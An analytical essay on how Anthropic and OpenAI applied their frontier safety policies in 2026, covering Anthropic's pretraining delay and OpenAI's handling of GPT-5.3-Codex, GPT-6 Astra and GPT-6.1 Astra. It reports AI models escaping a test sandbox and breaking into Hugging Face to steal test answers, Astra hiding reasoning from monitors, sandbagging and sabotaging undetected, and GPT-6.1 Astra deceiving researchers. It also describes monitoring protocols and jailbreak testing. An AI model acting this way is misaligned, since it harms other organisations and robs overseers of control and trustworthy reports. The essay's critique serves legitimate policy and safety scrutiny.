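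Karnofsky concludes that a commitment works best as a forcing function when the target is ambitious but achievable. This is convincing advice on getting engineers to build things, but the old policy was also meant to set the conditions for stopping. A standard based on what a company can achieve may fall well short of what the danger requires, in which case meeting it doesn't justify going ahead. TEPCO, for example, modified its pumps for a 5.7-metre tsunami, but the one that hit Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 was much higher.

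### A rule that its author can change

Critics of version 3.0 replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can delete the commitment when it would have to pause. Many of them had heard Anthropic's employees describe the policy as a real constraint, and some said that people had chosen jobs or supported the company partly on that basis. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it.

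Karnofsky accepts that the company bears responsibility for the impression. He defends the change by saying that a voluntary pause was never the main aim of such policies. He and others hoped they would make companies work harder on safeguards and give governments practices to turn into law. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can change its policy at will, saying this revision took about a year of effort.

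The old text partly supports him. An escape clause in a footnote to version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

But the clause described an exception that, by Anthropic's own account in version 3.0, was likely enough to prepare for but had not yet happened. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic began with strict safeguards under the old policy and would relax them if rivals were careless, whereas under the new one it begins with weaker safeguards and adds stricter ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same safeguards if every company knew what the others were doing. In practice, companies know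 little about each other's safeguards, so the starting point will often decide the outcome.

The critics are right that the policy didn't bind Anthropic in the way a licence binds a nuclear operator, but it did lead the company to build the classifiers and to explain itself in public when it changed course. Some critics also argued that public anger was the only penalty for breaking the promise, so people who want future promises to mean something have to impose it. Karnofsky would prefer readers to judge each change on its merits without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. That would suit a company that revises its rules for good reasons, but it would also make it easier to revise them for bad ones, and outsiders can't always tell the difference.

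Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep its promise to pause and fall behind when it did, keep the promise but use the escape clause, or drop the promise and say why. They preferred the third. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and thought relying on the escape clause would encourage it to argue that its own models added little risk. They also welcomed the Risk Reports, partly because these covered internal models.

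Williams and Freund still have substantial concerns. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, because reporting high risk will not alarm governments the way a pause would. Other developers may copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest modest promises it could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. These would restrict the company without committing it to a pause that might last years.

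### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed *pretraining* (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) for its next model. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had recently decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. No incident had prompted the delay, which moved the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January.

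Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents these steps as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic never announced a pause while its policy required one in some circumstances, but it chose to delay a model nine months after dropping that requirement. This counts against the view that only a firm rule can make a company stop. Anthropic delayed the model even though it had argued in February that pausing alone could leave careful developers behind. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but evidently thought a six-week delay was acceptable.

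Much else had changed by November, so the comparison isn't a fair test of rules against discretion. Models were far more capable, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company faced mounting criticism from safety researchers who had once been its allies. It had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. The share price rose on the news of the delay, and a company may find it much harder to use its discretion well when investors react badly.

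In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could improve safety a lot if Anthropic uses it to produce better protection for the weights and better alignment that would otherwise have come too late, but if that work would have been ready in time anyway, the company has mostly just started later.

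Amodei said Anthropic's six-week delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The people who want to train the model will therefore also judge whether they have done enough to start. Anthropic was right to set a higher standard first and then delay to meet it, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company has met a standard that consists of its own satisfaction.

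Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about a temporary slowdown earlier in the autumn. He told Fortune (2026) that the slowdown was a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. When the decision is left to Anthropic's discretion, outsiders have little basis for predicting which it will do.

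Amodei also seems to want a rule, as long as it covers everyone. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he called for blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This proposal resembles the promise Anthropic gave up in February, but it would also apply to the company's rivals, and Amodei could not revise it.

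## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to pause. OpenAI still had such a promise in August 2026, when it announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the higher of the two levels in its framework. It released Astra 27 days later. In that time, the company had to determine what safeguards a Critical model needs, check that Astra had them, and decide whether to release it.

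### A halt with no written way out

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

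The framework doesn't contain that standard. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards for the High level only, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

OpenAI had a fair reason to wait before writing the standard, since nobody in early 2025 could have described good protections for abilities that no model had. Requiring a halt until a standard is written is also stricter than writing a lenient one too soon. But waiting meant that OpenAI would probably write the standard while a valuable model was on hold, which is when people are most tempted to write an easy one. Older reactor licensing had a similar weakness, because the regulator left its main safety finding until the plant was built. The halt also ends once OpenAI has *specified* the standard, so OpenAI, which would want to restart, decides when it can.

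Safeguards for any Critical model still in development must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The same phrase governs the release of a High model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from when the framework was new, criticized the phrase for setting no level of assurance. That aim would be right for any dangerous ability, so the phrase doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular filter is good enough.

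When OpenAI published the framework, it said it was adding more detail about how it would design safeguards and verify that they work. It added some, but the framework lets OpenAI choose the pass marks for each release and doesn't require it to publish them before testing.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

OpenAI first used the High level for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how the company applied "sufficiently minimize". Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the program that monitors conversations for dangerous requests. They found six *universal* jailbreaks, which worked on every sample request they had been given, and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

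OpenAI decided that its testers' findings should not block the release. The monitor was only one layer of protection, and the company expected to catch users who got past it and to fix the weaknesses. The decision may have been sound, but OpenAI hadn't said beforehand how many universal jailbreaks would block the release.

The public argument was about a different safeguard, protection against *misalignment*, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The framework requires this protection for a model at the High level in cybersecurity before OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally. The list of requirements attaches no other condition, but the description of the danger, in the next column of the same table, refers to models that also have *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

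The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without this protection. If so, the company had departed from its own framework and might therefore have broken California's SB 53. OpenAI answered that it needed the protection only for models with long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It had already given this interpretation in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

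OpenAI was right that the text was ambiguous. The early review of the framework had listed the protection as "probably" required and noted that this might depend on autonomy, so OpenAI did not invent the second reading to suit this model. But it had had ten months to fix the text, and it settled the question in its own favour on the day of the release.

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on these risks. If the Midas Project's interpretation of the rule was right, the company would have struggled to show that it complied.

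OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. For long-range autonomy, it had no robust test and no threshold, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that the model had not shown the ability. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity standard to both questions, it would probably have needed the extra protection. The conclusion that required less protection came from the weaker test, but this doesn't show that anyone manipulated the classification.

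The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling seems to have followed. OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in a later version of the framework.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and a more capable research prototype. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, where OpenAI was measuring how well they could attack software.

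Elicitation, which means testing for the most a model can do, had created part of the danger. It requires removing the refusals and filters that would hide the model's abilities, and OpenAI had removed them. The company later said that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. If so, it already had protection that worked but applied it only when customers used the model. A safeguard standard that applies only from release can miss the riskiest stage, when developers run the model without its protections to classify it.

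That left the isolated environment as the main safeguard, and nobody had verified it well enough. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that the company had failed to confirm that its secure and isolated environment was in fact secure and isolated.

Several safety advocates thought the models had already reached the Critical level. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Calvin asking whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical safeguards before continuing. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the models met the Critical threshold on a plain reading, but saw room for dispute. The first route to Critical requires attacks on flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face would count. The second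 depends on what makes a target well protected, which the framework doesn't define.

OpenAI didn't answer the question directly. It deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, which in practice stopped work on that model. In September it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it apparently never gave the prototype that label. Johnston also returned to the February dispute and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. The models had reportedly acted on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly argue that they lacked long-range autonomy.

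### From a possible Critical model to a release

OpenAI described what followed in a series of announcements, starting on 7 August with *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The training OpenAI paused was mostly *reinforcement learning*, a stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

| 2026 | Astra's classification and safeguards | Training and other internal work |
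|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI strengthens its research systems | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release |
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out the Critical level | Astra work that falls short of stricter security controls stops, and the rest continues |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes its new requirements | Some Astra training runs under them, but the largest planned run is on hold |
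| 28 August | No announcement | OpenAI restarts a large run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra Critical and declares its safeguards sufficient | Some smaller experimental runs remain on hold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra | |

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. It's hard to say how much the framework contributed to the pause. OpenAI later said the two weeks began in the aftermath of the incident, and it might have stopped some training even without a written rule, since its models had just attacked another company.

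OpenAI's 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), set out requirements for security, monitoring and alignment. The security requirements are meant to ensure that breaking into one part of the research system doesn't by itself give a model access to the internet. Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers any use of tools.

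OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring systems detect worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, and a company would be unlikely to use that much just for appearances.

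The alignment requirement is much looser. OpenAI said it now needed "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, without saying how strong.

### The evidence that Astra was safe enough

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on two main tests. The first gave the models harmful requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a jailbreak. Astra refused 91.5% of them and Sol 59%. The second used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident, and added *honeypots*, decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

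These are large improvements. The share of jailbroken requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But a comparison with an older model can't show that the new one is safe enough, especially when the new one is also more dangerous. Neither the framework nor the August announcements gave a pass mark for either test, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had required 90% or would have accepted 80%.

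Repeated attempts matter here, as they did for the invented misuse filter. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. The real figure could be much lower because Astra has other protections behind its refusals, including filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, but the announcement included no figures on how well those work.

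OpenAI's announcement omits the number of honeypot tests, so the result is hard to interpret. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, a model that would attack a decoy up to about 3% of the time could still plausibly have made no attempts. A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than Sol, because it had more control over the reasoning it wrote down and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These abilities weaken both the evidence from behavioural tests and monitoring, which was one of the safeguards meant to catch what those tests missed.

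The company replied that Astra had done these things largely because researchers instructed it to, and that without such instructions it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because a model that reveals less in its written reasoning might also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

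The order of events was also a little odd, because OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September while it was still running a new round of automated attacks on them. Two days later it reported that it had carried out new rounds, so the release did not come before the testing. But a bad result after the declaration would have forced the company to retract a public statement just before a launch.

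At first, OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and it accepted that its protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate users. These measures lower the risk from jailbreaks, but they don't establish whether the remaining risk was low enough.

### Did OpenAI halt?

OpenAI presented its actions as what the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, in line with the framework. But the framework's word is "halt", and after 7 August OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls.

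OpenAI can still defend this on a literal reading. The halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and until 1 September the company had said only that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had done so. By then it had new requirements in place, so it never had to halt fully. But almost any company could use this defence, because a developer could always avoid a halt by finishing the standard before it finished classifying the model.

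It also fits badly with OpenAI's own practice. In February OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough to apply the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. If the same caution applies at Critical, the clause required a halt from 7 August until OpenAI had specified the standard. OpenAI listed some stricter controls that day and might argue that these were a sufficient specification, but on 18 August it described requirements that it had defined and begun to put in place over the preceding weeks. Some work on Astra continued in the meantime, which on this reading looks like a breach of the clause.

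The July critics would apply the Critical threshold even earlier. If the models that attacked Hugging Face were already Critical, OpenAI should have halted their development then. It did shut down the prototype, which was the stronger candidate for a Critical rating, and it rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Whether OpenAI complied therefore depends largely on its own classification, which it didn't explain publicly.

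A partial halt may well have been better for safety than a complete one. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving work to its more secure systems, and a total halt could have stopped researchers from finding out how Astra misbehaves. That would have been a good reason to waive the clause openly. OpenAI could have said that the clause called for a halt and explained why it would continue certain kinds of work. Instead, it presented a partial pause as compliance. This left the clause with a weaker meaning than its words suggest, and the next Critical model may be judged by that weaker meaning.

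The Critical standard is also hard to find. The closest public version is a passage in the announcement of 1 September. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against well-protected systems, and OpenAI must be able to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. OpenAI declared in the same announcement that Astra met these requirements. It may have had a fuller internal standard before it tested the model, but outsiders saw the standard and the verdict at the same time.

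OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, but it did not. It told Axios in August that it was rewriting the document, yet it designated and released Astra under the April 2025 thresholds. The rewrite came too late to serve as a precommitment for Astra, though it could still be valuable for later models if it contains a Critical standard with pass marks.

### Signs of pressure to release

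The most direct evidence of deadline pressure comes from before the July incident. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

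The newspaper had seen the messages, so its account of the exchange doesn't rest only on the employees' memories. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, which supports part of the complaint. In the emails, executives gave the release date as a reason to move faster when staff had raised a concern about verification, but this can't show that better monitoring would have stopped the break-in. In response to the report, OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on the problems people reported.

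Release dates were probably not the only cause. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about security practices before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. If the problem is that old, removing one deadline wouldn't fix it.

The reported breakup of OpenAI's preparedness team is weaker evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in and while preparing to go public. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed protections against them. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

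In both accounts, senior staff take charge of separate subjects, so the accounts differ less than they seem to. This arrangement could work well, and nobody appears to have lost a job. But if the report has the date right, OpenAI reorganised the people who assess dangerous capabilities about a week before it announced that Astra might be Critical, which would have made that month harder for them even if the reorganisation was sensible.

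A later dispute concerned three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. They addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had worked on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on *safety cases*, written arguments that a system is safe enough.

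They denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's norms for working with outside experts. They wrote that the sudden dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to honour a public commitment its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They also wanted the company to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

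The letter gives only the researchers' side of a personnel dispute, and it doesn't allege that OpenAI rushed Astra or skipped a safeguard. The researchers counted the Hugging Face investigation and that summer's work with outside auditors among their proudest achievements. The letter is indirectly relevant to the Astra case. OpenAI doesn't have to publish the advisory group's recommendations, so outsiders depend heavily on staff and independent evaluators to learn whether anyone objected to a release. If the researchers are right that colleagues have become afraid to speak, the public record of future decisions will be less complete. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so concern about the speed of development went well beyond the three of them.

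### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which is the best evidence against explaining its decisions by release pressure alone. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

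OpenAI refused to approve the system and made that refusal public. It gave up a planned product because of how the model behaved, not because the model lacked a filter or security for its weights. A rule requiring only that certain safeguards be in place might have allowed the model's release.

The refusal cost OpenAI less than it might have, because the company had released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that same month and still had new products to sell. It also came at a time of intense public scrutiny, as did the FAA's refusal, soon after the MAX crashes, to let Boeing's 777X begin certification flights. OpenAI hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so nobody outside the company can check whether GPT-6 Astra had met it a few weeks earlier.
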